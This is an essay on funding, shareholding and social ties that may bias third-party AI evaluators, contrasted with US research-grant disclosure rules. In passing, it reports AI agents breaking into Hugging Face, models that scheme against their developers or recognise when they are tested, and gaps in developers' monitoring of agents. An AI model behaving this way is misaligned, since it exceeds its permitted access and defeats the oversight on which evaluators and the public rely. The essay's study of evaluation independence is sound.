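# Disclosure of Funding and Affiliations by AI Evaluators and Red-Teamers

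## AI evaluators, conflicts of interest and the case for disclosure

Third-party evaluators are organisations that test artificial intelligence systems they did not build, or examine the safety practices of the companies that built them. They focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which only a few developers train, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Developers keep much of the evidence about their models confidential, so governments, customers and the public often have to rely on an evaluator's judgement of how dangerous a model is. Many evaluators have ties to the developers they examine. Some used to work for a developer, some receive fees or free computing power, and most need the developer's consent for their next evaluation. A disclosure regime is the set of rules on who must report such ties, to whom and when, who checks the reports,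 and what happens when someone fails to report.

### Who evaluates AI systems

Developers test their own models first, and in some respects they are better placed to do so than anyone else. In *Independent Evaluations* (2024), the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, judged internal evaluations more mature than external ones and noted that developers already have the relevant material. But it thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, because a firm may judge itself more leniently than an outsider would. It cited the IEEE, an engineers' association, which had called self-certification by software developers "a clear conflict of interest".

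Nonprofit groups do much of the best-known outside evaluation. METR measures what models can do and reviews developers' own risk assessments, and Transluce studies behaviours such as deception and manipulation. Apollo Research, another research organisation, looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. Commercial firms sell evaluation alongside other services. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) gives the example of Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients. Governments also have their own institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Red-teamers are people or firms who deliberately attack a model to find its failures. Many are freelance specialists, in chemistry or computer security for instance, whom developers hire on short contracts.

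Several of these groups may test the same model. According to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), the US and UK government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and a third private group, Pattern Labs, all tested its o3 model before release. They tested early checkpoints (saved versions of a model still in training) and launch candidates.

Other evaluators examine a developer's reasoning more than its model. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its own systems, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an outside opinion on one of those reports. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

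The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, describes AI evaluation as "relatively nascent". According to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, outside evaluators have lacked the time and access for rigorous tests.

### The move inside the developers in autumn 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators usually saw a model only shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing this late misses a good deal. A misaligned model can do harm inside the company long before release. Much of the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can see by querying a finished model. And models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Apollo's example was the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's autonomous agents broke into Hugging Face,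 a platform for sharing AI models. The behaviour arose well before outsiders would normally have tested the model.

In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed as a remedy that each frontier company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the step at once. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on 12 September (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

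Gyges thought the comparison to bank supervision was badly wrong. A bank supervisor has legal authority, whereas METR, the evaluator Amodei had named, would have only the authority Anthropic chose to allow it. Gyges also doubted that METR had the staff for the job or enough distance from the people it would be checking. The objection about authority seems hard to answer while the arrangement remains voluntary.

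(Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "The objection about authority is hard to answer while the whole arrangement remains voluntary.")

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies concluded the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which takes its name from Trump's campaign to rebrand artificial intelligence. Martinez (2026), in *Donald Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Agreement With Awkward Misspelling*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI firm. The Accord is voluntary. Its signatories agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls, have outside auditors or evaluators assess those controls, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings.

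Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the text does not settle who is qualified to be an outside assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules. *Fortune* discloses this above the column.

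In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. It also announced employee-like access for a METR team, and was working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment, while Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions.

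OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Their access was narrower than Altman had promised. Researchers who spoke to NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six weeks on site do not amount to employee-like access.

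Embedding evaluators with a developer gives them better evidence but makes their independence harder for outsiders to judge. They work in the developer's offices, and the developer decides how much they see. Readers may see very little. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers who cannot inspect the evidence have to rely on what they know about the evaluators.

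### What a conflict of interest is

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1993, the political theorist Dennis Thompson distinguished a professional's primary interest from secondary ones. The primary interest is whatever the profession exists to serve, such as a patient's health or the validity of research. Secondary interests include money, advancement, reputation and loyalty to friends. In 2009 the US Institute of Medicine used that distinction to define a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances creating a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgement or action about a primary one.

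An AI evaluator's primary interest is to give an accurate account of a model or of a company's safety practices. Hoping for a job at the developer is a secondary interest, and there is nothing shameful in it. Thompson argued that secondary interests are usually legitimate but can become a problem when they gain too much weight.

A conflict of interest is defined by the risk of biased judgement, so an evaluator who owns shares in a developer has one even if their report is scrupulously fair. This may seem unjust to honest people, but the definition is practical because outsiders can observe a shareholding or a contract, whereas they cannot observe an evaluator's motives, which are often unclear even to the evaluator.

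Conflicts also differ in severity, which the Institute of Medicine proposed judging by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it would do. A small fee for an afternoon of red-teaming rates low on both measures, while a large shareholding rates high on both if it is held by someone whose report bears on whether a company releases a dangerous model.

### Disclosing, managing and forbidding

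Disclosure means reporting a tie without removing it. Bak-Coleman (2026) explains in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1, a December 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, allows a competitor to hold equity in an evaluator if the stake is disclosed.

Managing a conflict of interest means limiting what the person may do. Bak-Coleman cites the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, whose guideline panels let members with relevant ties to a company discuss the recommendations those ties affect but not vote on them. Full recusal is stricter and removes the person from that piece of work. In AI evaluation, the company under examination may decide when these limits apply. For example, OpenAI can screen Transluce's embedded staff for conflicts of interest before approving them.

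A rule can prohibit a tie between an evaluator and a developer outright, as Anthropic's criterion on equity does. Readers then do not have to work out how a shareholding might affect a report, because no evaluator has one. But a ban on every former employee would exclude many of the people who know where to look for problems. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to evaluating models.

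Disclosure avoids that drawback and takes little effort, which helps to explain its appeal. But it does not reduce the risk, and it leaves readers to deal with it.

### The case for disclosure in five premises

The argument that disclosure makes evaluators' findings trustworthy depends on five premises:

1. The rule names the ties that matter.
2. People report those ties.
3. Someone checks the reports, and a failure to report has consequences.
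4. Readers learn of the ties and adjust their trust correctly.
5. Disclosing a tie does not itself make the conduct of the person who discloses it worse.

If all five hold, readers will trust findings in proportion to their merit.

Losses under the first two premises compound. If a rule covers four-fifths of the ties that matter, and evaluators report four-fifths of those, readers learn of 64 per cent. They can't tell that the other 36 per cent is missing, because an evaluator who conceals a tie looks the same as one who has none, and looks better than one who disclosed a tie. Without the third premise, a disclosure rule can therefore penalise evaluators for being candid.

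The fourth premise requires more than general suspicion, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an evaluator with no ties to the developer passes 90 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of unsafe ones, while a friendly evaluator passes 98 per cent and 60 per cent. A reader who starts at even odds should be about 82 per cent confident that a model is safe if the first evaluator passes it, but only 62 per cent if the second does. A fail is stronger evidence when it comes from the friendly evaluator, which hardly ever fails a safe model. The reader should then be 95 per cent confident that the model is unsafe, compared with 89 per cent if the untied evaluator fails it. A disclosure statement reports that a tie exists but gives none of these percentages, so the reader has to guess them.

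The fifth premise, which is easy to overlook, is that declaring an interest does not make people more likely to act on it. But someone who has given fair warning may feel freer to do so. If that happens often enough, disclosure could leave readers worse off even when everyone complies.

Researchers can test each premise by comparing a rule with the ties known to sway judgement, checking declarations against payment records, counting the penalties, and running experiments on readers and on the people who disclose. AI evaluation is too new to have produced much evidence of this kind. US agencies that fund scientific research have a far longer record, having required financial disclosures since the 1990s.

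## The ties that can bias an AI evaluation

Fees are the most obvious tie that a disclosure rule for AI evaluators has to name. Evaluators also accept free computing power and donations, some have friends at the companies they examine, and nearly all hope the developer will invite them back. Evaluators make so many judgement calls that any of these ties can shift a finding without anyone writing anything false.

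### Where bias can enter

An evaluator decides how hard to try to draw out a model's dangerous skill before giving up. Suppose each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of succeeding. Someone who stops after five attempts will find the skill 41 per cent of the time, and someone who makes twenty will find it 88 per cent of the time. If the less persistent evaluator finds nothing, the statement "we saw no sign of this ability" is true but misleading.

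The choice of analysis also leaves room for bias. In its autumn assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the capability scores of the company's models had recently grown 1.9 times as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR published the range and warned that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had "multiple plausible interpretations". An evaluator who wanted to please Anthropic could have picked a convenient figure and defended it honestly. It is not obvious which figure Anthropic would have preferred, since fast progress raises safety worries but also makes the company look good as it prepares to sell shares to the public.

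A developer can also influence how an evaluator's findings are worded. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

### Fees and free computing power

A fee gives an evaluator a reason to want the next contract. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that the group generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate, because it wants evaluation to develop as larger, established industries have. Apollo refuses any payment that depends on the outcome, as well as separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Those rules prevent a bonus for a clean report, but they don't remove the incentive to win repeat business.

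Some evaluators sell developers much more than evaluations. Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, pointed to Scale AI, which supplied training data to developers while ranking their models on a private leaderboard. A firm in that position has a reason to choose test questions that suit its clients, whose high scores also advertise its data. (Maini had a tie of his own, to DatologyAI, another company in the data business.)

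METR takes no money from AI companies, but it does accept what it calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the small units of text by which developers measure and sell the use of their models. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Gyges objects that tokens are the main thing these companies sell, and thinks METR's are worth many millions of dollars, though Gyges does not suggest that METR would resell them.

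Evaluators have to run a model to test it, so free tokens for testing are little more than access, but free tokens for an evaluator's other research are a subsidy. Anthropic wrote in October that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally, and a large enough subsidy would strain that criterion. METR could probably replace much of the subsidy with its own money. According to METR's *Updates*, the group raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which would buy a great deal of time on public models but could not buy access to unreleased ones.

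### Donations from employees and shareholders

In 2025 Transluce received 32 per cent of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* gives both figures and describes all the money as unrestricted donations. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves, and as of 3 November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations.

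Unrestricted gifts leave the donor no say over the work, but a donor can stop giving. A damaging report on Anthropic might upset people who supplied nearly a third of Transluce's income, and might lower the value of the shares that enable some of them to give. The same funding could make Transluce harsher on Anthropic's rival OpenAI, which it examined on site this autumn. However, employees who pay for outside scrutiny of their own industry may want it to be tough. Transluce cannot show from its accounts which kind of donor it has. It does publish the proportions of its funding, refuse editorial control to any funder, and promise to disclose relevant funding alongside its findings.

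METR goes further and refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In an earlier, undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Beth Barnes of METR said the group was open to gifts from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. Barnes conceded that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". The later ban shows that an evaluator with enough other donors can do without this money, but for Transluce, giving up 38 per cent of its revenue would be a serious loss.

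Donors who hold a developer's shares are harder to trace, because their money often passes through several organisations. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of nonprofit work on AI. Gyges notes that its main backers, Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, are investors in Anthropic. They give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR split off in 2023. Gyges says METR has mostly cut that tie, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but admits to having no proof.

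METR's published list of supporters, which it presents as incomplete, includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences but not Coefficient, Good Ventures or RAND. Jaan Tallinn, the fund's main backer, led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, took part in it. Either may since have sold or given away his shares.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, expects defenders to reply that some of these billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. That would matter, since the donor would no longer profit personally. But a charity that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when the price rises, and evaluators are among those who hope to receive it. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell and that a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded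 the inspectors. The comparison is a fair test of how the arrangement looks, but it is little help in judging how strongly a donor's shareholding affects an evaluator two or three grants removed, who may not know about it.

### Shares and rival investors

An evaluator who owns shares in a developer could lose money if they write a harsh report. One report will rarely move the share price of a company that Gyges values at a trillion dollars, so the financial incentive may be weak for anyone with a modest holding. But shareholders also tend to want their company to do well, and that may influence them more than the money they might lose.

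The public record on financial interests consists mostly of precautions. Transluce itself holds no equity in developers, and it recuses anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer, whether directly or through a spouse or dependant, from evaluating that developer's systems. Apollo also recuses individuals with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. These rules show that the evaluators think the risk of bias is real, but not that a shareholding has ever changed a finding.

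Investment by a competitor creates the opposite temptation. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's Series A funding round in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic has kept its stake, a company it partly owns is now examining its closest rival. Goodfire might judge OpenAI too severely, or too gently to look fair. OpenAI might also hesitate to show it commercially sensitive material, which would weaken the assessment even if Goodfire's judgement were perfect. Bak-Coleman, who drew attention to the case, notes that one cannot tell from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A small stake with no board seat would be a much milder conflict than a large one with voting rights.

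### Friends, former colleagues and the next invitation

In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it worked out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosted some AI company staff. Since October, six METR employees have worked in Anthropic's offices.

Friends may give each other the benefit of the doubt, and few people enjoy embarrassing a friend in public. Gyges compares METR with an auditor. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under that standard. Gyges also raises family ties. Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Coefficient whom METR thanked in some of its early work, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.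 Gyges praises METR's candour about its social ties but thinks the disclosure understates them.

Friendships also bring knowledge, because someone who talks to a developer's engineers every week may hear about a problem that no formal request would uncover. An accountant can follow established auditing standards and inspect a standard set of books, whereas AI evaluators are still working out what to ask for. That is a reason to tolerate some closeness between the developer and the people who gather evidence, but a much weaker reason to let the same people write the conclusions.

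Evaluators who have worked for a developer can end up judging something they helped to make. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Luke Hewitt, who consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion, is listed as a contributor on the system card for its GPT-4o model, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The prospect of a job at a developer can also bias an evaluator, and one evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. Such overlaps will be common as long as evaluators and developers recruit from the same small group. Barnes wrote that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at the developers and compete with the developers' pay.

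Dependence on future access affects even an evaluator with no money or friends at stake. METR lists seven pieces of work on Anthropic's models, risk reports or monitoring between October 2025 and November 2026, and most of them needed the company's cooperation. Gyges argues that METR's staff know Anthropic can ask them to leave. Even without an explicit threat, this can bias an evaluator who wonders, when choosing between two defensible sentences, which one makes the next project more likely. This tie seems the hardest to escape because the evaluator would have to give up the work.

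### When evaluators publish unwelcome findings

METR's reviews of Anthropic are more critical than they would be if these ties controlled what evaluators wrote. In May 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR thought was too small and coarse to show much. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the claim on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

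Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, were harsher still, calling the company's August report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review. METR staff have also found new weaknesses in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents.

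This record is evidence against the claim that METR merely approves what Anthropic does, but it does not settle whether the ties have any effect. In May, October and November, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning or its thresholds and then agreed that the risk was low. An accurate evaluator would write this if the risk was low, but a slightly too friendly one might write it even if the risk was not low. A developer can tolerate criticism of its arguments, but a finding that it should not release a model would harm it far more and would be a better test of both the developer and the evaluator.

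### What sponsorship does to medical research

The best evidence that a sponsor's money changes results comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) covered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug and device studies with studies funded in other ways. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). The estimate for harms was too imprecise to show a difference.

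The sponsored studies did not look worse by the usual measures of quality, and they did somewhat better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment). A reader who checked only for standard flaws would have missed the difference. Sponsors can influence a trial in ways that such checks do not capture, such as comparing their product with a weak treatment or leaving a disappointing study unpublished. The sponsored studies' conclusions also agreed with their results less often. Some of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since companies may prefer to fund trials of products they already expect to succeed.

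These figures apply best when a developer pays for an evaluation of its own model, which is close to the arrangement Lundh and colleagues studied. They apply less well to METR, which takes no fee, and still less to gifts from a developer's employees or to friendships. The finding about conclusions may be the most useful for AI, because few people outside the field can interpret the raw results of an evaluation. Most will rely on the summary, which a developer may have had a chance to edit.

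AI evaluation has no comparable body of evidence, but Bansal and Maini ran a small simulation that bears on evaluators who also supply training data. They trained one copy of a model on answers written by GPT-4o and another on answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o and Claude then each judged the two copies on 805 queries. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on its own answers 51 per cent of the time, while Claude preferred that same copy 39 per cent of the time. This gap of about 12 percentage points arose with no money involved and no intention to cheat.

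Bansal and Maini also calculated a separate bias score for each judge, 12.9 per cent for GPT-4o and 10.5 per cent for Claude. They suggested that the difference might reflect how the two models evaluate, but it probably does not, because both scores are the same gap of 93 votes divided by different totals. The judges disagreed in the direction expected from their role in the training, but the experiment cannot show how much each judge contributed to the disagreement. It also used AI models in place of the human experts whom real data companies employ.

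### Is a shared worldview a conflict of interest?

Many evaluators believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. METR says on its website that humanity could lose control of AI systems, and it exists to provide early warning. Bak-Coleman describes many members of the AI Evaluator Forum as part of a network that grew with funding from effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and has put much of its funding into AI risk. People move between evaluators, charities and AI companies, and often share a view of what matters.

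A conviction of this kind could bias a finding in either direction. It might lead an evaluator to read an ambiguous result as a sign of danger, or to be lenient towards a developer that seems to share the evaluator's fears, in the belief that a careful company should stay ahead of careless ones.

Under the definition in the previous section, a conflict needs a secondary interest, something the evaluator stands to gain or lose. An evaluator's belief about AI risk, whether worried or sceptical, is part of their judgement and not in itself such an interest. If every firm opinion counted as a conflict, everyone who knew the subject would have one, and readers would learn nothing from a declaration. Bero and Grundy argued similarly in 2016 that treating every kind of interest in medicine as a conflict makes the real conflicts harder to manage.

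A belief becomes tied to an interest when something valuable depends on holding it. An organisation that raises money to study catastrophic risk might raise less if it found the risk to be small. A researcher might lose standing among friends by reaching the wrong answer. These are secondary interests in the ordinary sense, and an evaluator can declare the funding in a sentence, though not the friendships. A better safeguard against bias from the belief itself is to have people with different expectations examine the same evidence, and to choose the tests before anyone sees the results.

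### Is a donation from a former employee a conflict?

Transluce counts a donor as a developer's employee only if the person worked there at the time of the gift. METR's ban likewise refers to employees. Transluce's percentages would therefore include a donation from a new recruit who held no shares in the developer, but not one from an engineer who had resigned the day before, even if all the money came from the developer's shares and the engineer still held millions of dollars' worth.

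A donor can create a conflict of interest for an evaluator even after leaving the developer. A former employee who has kept a large holding still gains when the developer prospers, and an evaluator who hopes for another gift has a reason to keep that donor happy. Current employment is easy to check, but checking it alone misses this risk. If the donor has sold the shares, the financial link to the developer is gone, though loyalty or a grudge may remain. A small single gift from such a person would hardly matter. A gift that paid for a third of the evaluator's staff would be worth disclosing in any case, along with the donor's old job, because the evaluator would be harmed by losing that funding.

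An evaluator can ask large donors whether they hold shares in a developer, then publish the percentage of its own revenue that comes from those who do. Transluce's 38 per cent does not measure this, because it may include gifts from employees with little stake in their company's success and leaves out former employees with a large stake.

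## What grant agencies ask researchers to disclose, and why the terms confused them

Since the 1990s, US agencies that fund scientific research have had to decide which ties matter, as Transluce has with its donors. They run two disclosure systems. In the first, under a rule of the Public Health Service (the group of federal health agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health, or NIH), researchers tell their university about outside financial interests such as fees and shares. In the second, the grant application, researchers tell the funding agency about their jobs and about the money, laboratories and other help available to them.

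In 2020, White House officials described a case that involved both systems. According to GAO's *Federal Research* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, a university researcher received $10 million in NIH grants over 11 years without disclosing membership of a foreign government's talent recruitment programme. The researcher had also founded a foreign biotechnology company and was its main shareholder. The Public Health Service rule covers the shares but not the membership, which only the application forms could have revealed.

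### One consulting fee, step by step

Suppose a professor has earned $8,000 in the past year advising a publicly traded drug company and now wants NIH money to study one of its drugs. The rule that applies dates from *Responsibility of Applicants for Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2011), by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH.

The professor must report the fee to a designated university official by the time of the application. The fee counts as a significant financial interest because the company's payments over the previous 12 months, plus the value of any shares the professor holds in it, total more than $5,000. The total includes payments to the professor's spouse and dependent children, and shares they own. If the company were private, the professor would have to report any shares, whatever their value.

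The official then decides whether the fee is related to the research, which it is if the study could affect the company's finances. The university may ask the professor's opinion. A related interest is a financial conflict of interest only if it "could directly and significantly affect the design, conduct, or reporting" of the research. HHS used "significantly" to mean that the interest would have a material effect. If the official thinks an $8,000 fee would not have such an effect, the university only has to keep the form on file.

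If the official finds a conflict, the university must have a management plan in place before it spends any of the grant. The plan might require the professor to declare the fee in every publication, appoint an independent monitor, take the professor off part of the work, or end the consulting. The university sends NIH a report that names the professor and the company, gives the fee as a range ($5,000 to $9,999), explains why it conflicts with the research, and outlines the plan. The university must also check that the professor follows the plan and update NIH every year until the project ends. If the professor ends the tie before the university spends any grant money, the university sends NIH no report.

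The public can learn the professor's name and role, the company, the kind of interest and its rough value. The university may post these details on a website or send them within five business days to anyone who asks. It has to do this only for interests that the project's senior members still hold and that it has found to be conflicts.

These conditions exclude most of what researchers report. HHS estimated that 38,000 researchers had interests to disclose, and that writing management plans would cost $2.66 million a year, at $2,800 a plan. That works out to 950 plans, or one for every 40 of those researchers. On that estimate, the public would have no right to see what the other 39 in every 40 had reported. Many of those interests were no doubt harmless, but an outsider cannot check the university's judgement that they were.

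Some commenters on the draft rule wanted NIH or another outside body to decide what counts as a conflict, because a university that hopes to keep a grant has a conflict of its own. HHS replied that universities were best placed to understand each case, but accepted that their decisions would differ. One university may therefore treat a fee as a conflict when another would not.

### The Senate inquiries

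HHS had issued the original rule in 1995, in coordination with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research in most other sciences. The rule let researchers decide which of their interests were related to a grant, and universities largely accepted their answers without checking. In 2007 Charles Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, began comparing what researchers had told their universities with what drug companies said they had paid them.

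*Payments to Physicians* (Grassley, 2008) described the disclosure forms of three Harvard psychiatrists, Joseph Biederman, Thomas Spencer and Timothy Wilens, as "a mess". Grassley's staff struggled to work out which companies had paid them and how much. The forms suggested a couple of hundred thousand dollars over seven years. When Harvard and Massachusetts General Hospital asked the three to look again, Biederman and Wilens each reported more than $1.6 million and Spencer more than $1 million. Company records pointed to further payments. In a few cases, though, the doctors had disclosed more than the companies had, so at least some of the discrepancies came from poor record-keeping.

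Several of the payments came from a company whose drug the researchers had NIH grants to study. In 2000 Biederman received a grant to study atomoxetine, made by Eli Lilly, and disclosed less than $10,000 from the company. Lilly reported paying him more than $14,000. In 2004 Wilens received a grant to study the same drug. He later reported receiving $7,500 from Lilly that year, but Lilly reported $27,500. Both researchers gave figures below the rule's $10,000 threshold at the time, while Lilly's figures were above it.

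Charles Nemeroff, who chaired the psychiatry department at Emory University, led an NIH-funded study of five experimental antidepressants from GlaxoSmithKline. The NIH budgeted about $3.95 million for the study, according to a letter in the Congressional Record (2008). Grassley (2008) alleged that Nemeroff had failed to disclose most of the more than $900,000 in speaking fees and expenses he received from GlaxoSmithKline. Grassley (2009) pointed out that Emory's own conflict of interest committee had concluded in 2004 that Nemeroff had failed to disclose potential conflicts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Doctor accused in Congress’ probe*, Nemeroff kept taking large sums after signing a pledge to accept no more than $10,000 a year from any one company.

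HHS began revising the rule in May 2009. The reasons it gave included press reports of bias, letters from members of Congress, an instruction in a 2010 spending law, and a critical report by its own inspector general.

### What the 2011 revision changed

The best-known change halved the disclosure threshold from $10,000 to $5,000. HHS also began counting fees and shares together. Under the 1995 rule each had a separate $10,000 threshold, so a researcher with $9,000 in fees from a large company and $9,000 of its shares had nothing to report. The same researcher's total of $18,000 is now $13,000 over the threshold.

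A lower threshold would have done little about the cases Grassley found, because the payments he listed from Lilly to Biederman and Wilens already exceeded the old one. The researchers had apparently failed to follow a rule that covered those payments. A bill Grassley introduced with Senator Herb Kohl addressed that problem better, by requiring companies to publish their payments to doctors. Congress included such a requirement in the Affordable Care Act of 2010.

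The more important change to the rule was that universities, not researchers, now decide which interests are relevant to a grant. Researchers must report every significant interest related to any of their work for the university, including teaching and treating patients. HHS gave the example of a researcher who sits on a drug company's board and believes the company values their clinical experience, not their research. Under the old rule, that researcher might sincerely have left out the income. People tend to judge their own ties leniently, so this change probably closed a larger gap in disclosure than the new threshold did.

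HHS also changed the period the rule covers. Researchers used to estimate what a company would pay them over the next 12 months, and now they add up what it paid them over the last 12. Past payments are easier to document, and a researcher can no longer leave out a fee by claiming not to have expected it. But a large fee paid 13 months ago doesn't count. Commenters suggested covering both periods, or the whole length of the grant, but HHS declined because it thought annual updates and a 30-day deadline for reporting new interests were enough.

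The revision added payment for authorship to the examples of reportable income because HHS was worried about researchers who are listed as authors on publications they barely worked on. The revision also made researchers report trips that companies pay for, whatever the cost.

Under the old rule, researchers also did not have to disclose fees that any public or nonprofit body paid them for lectures and advisory work. HHS narrowed this exemption because companies with a stake in the research fund some nonprofits. Grassley had raised such a case in 2008. Two researchers who studied lung cancer screening sat on the board of a foundation that tobacco companies funded almost entirely, and their article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* had not made the source of the money clear. Grassley had no evidence that the money had influenced the research. Researchers often cannot tell who funds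 a nonprofit, so HHS asked them to report the income and left the university to find out who the funders were.

In 2010, HHS proposed making every university post its researchers' conflicts on a public website. After commenters objected to the cost and raised privacy concerns, HHS weakened the final rule to let universities answer written requests instead. Grassley (2012) complained to NIH that every institution should have had to post them. He was right that the difference matters, because a reader who has to write to a university must already suspect a particular researcher, while anyone can search a website for a company's name and find ties that nobody had thought to ask about.

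### What HHS chose to leave out

A few commenters wanted the rule to cover non-financial conflicts. HHS agreed that these can influence science but limited the rule to financial conflicts, partly because the law behind it refers specifically to them. It refused to include the interests of friends and more distant relatives because it thought this would make the rule ambiguous. It also postponed any rule on institutional conflicts, in which the university itself has a stake in the result. Commenters disagreed about what such a rule should contain, and HHS thought that requiring a policy without defining its scope would cause confusion.

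Other commenters asked for examples of interests that amount to a conflict. HHS declined because cases depend so much on context that it feared examples would confuse people. It also declined to list reportable relationships, out of concern that a list might leave out one that mattered. That concern is reasonable, since a general definition can cover arrangements nobody foresaw. But HHS could have kept the general definition and added examples marked as incomplete, as it did in the same rule for the measures a management plan might contain.

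The rule has hardly changed since. In August 2026, the eCFR still gave a 2011 source date for *Responsible Prospective Contractors* (2011), the companion rule for research contracts.

### Other support and the turn to foreign ties

NIH uses the term "other support" for all the resources available to a researcher from any source. NSF calls them "current and pending support". Grant applicants list these resources and give their professional appointments in a biographical sketch. The agencies mainly wanted to know whether the applicant had time for the project and whether another funder was already paying for the same work. A researcher can have other support without personal gain. For example, a free laboratory at a second university is other support, but the Public Health Service rule would not treat it as income.

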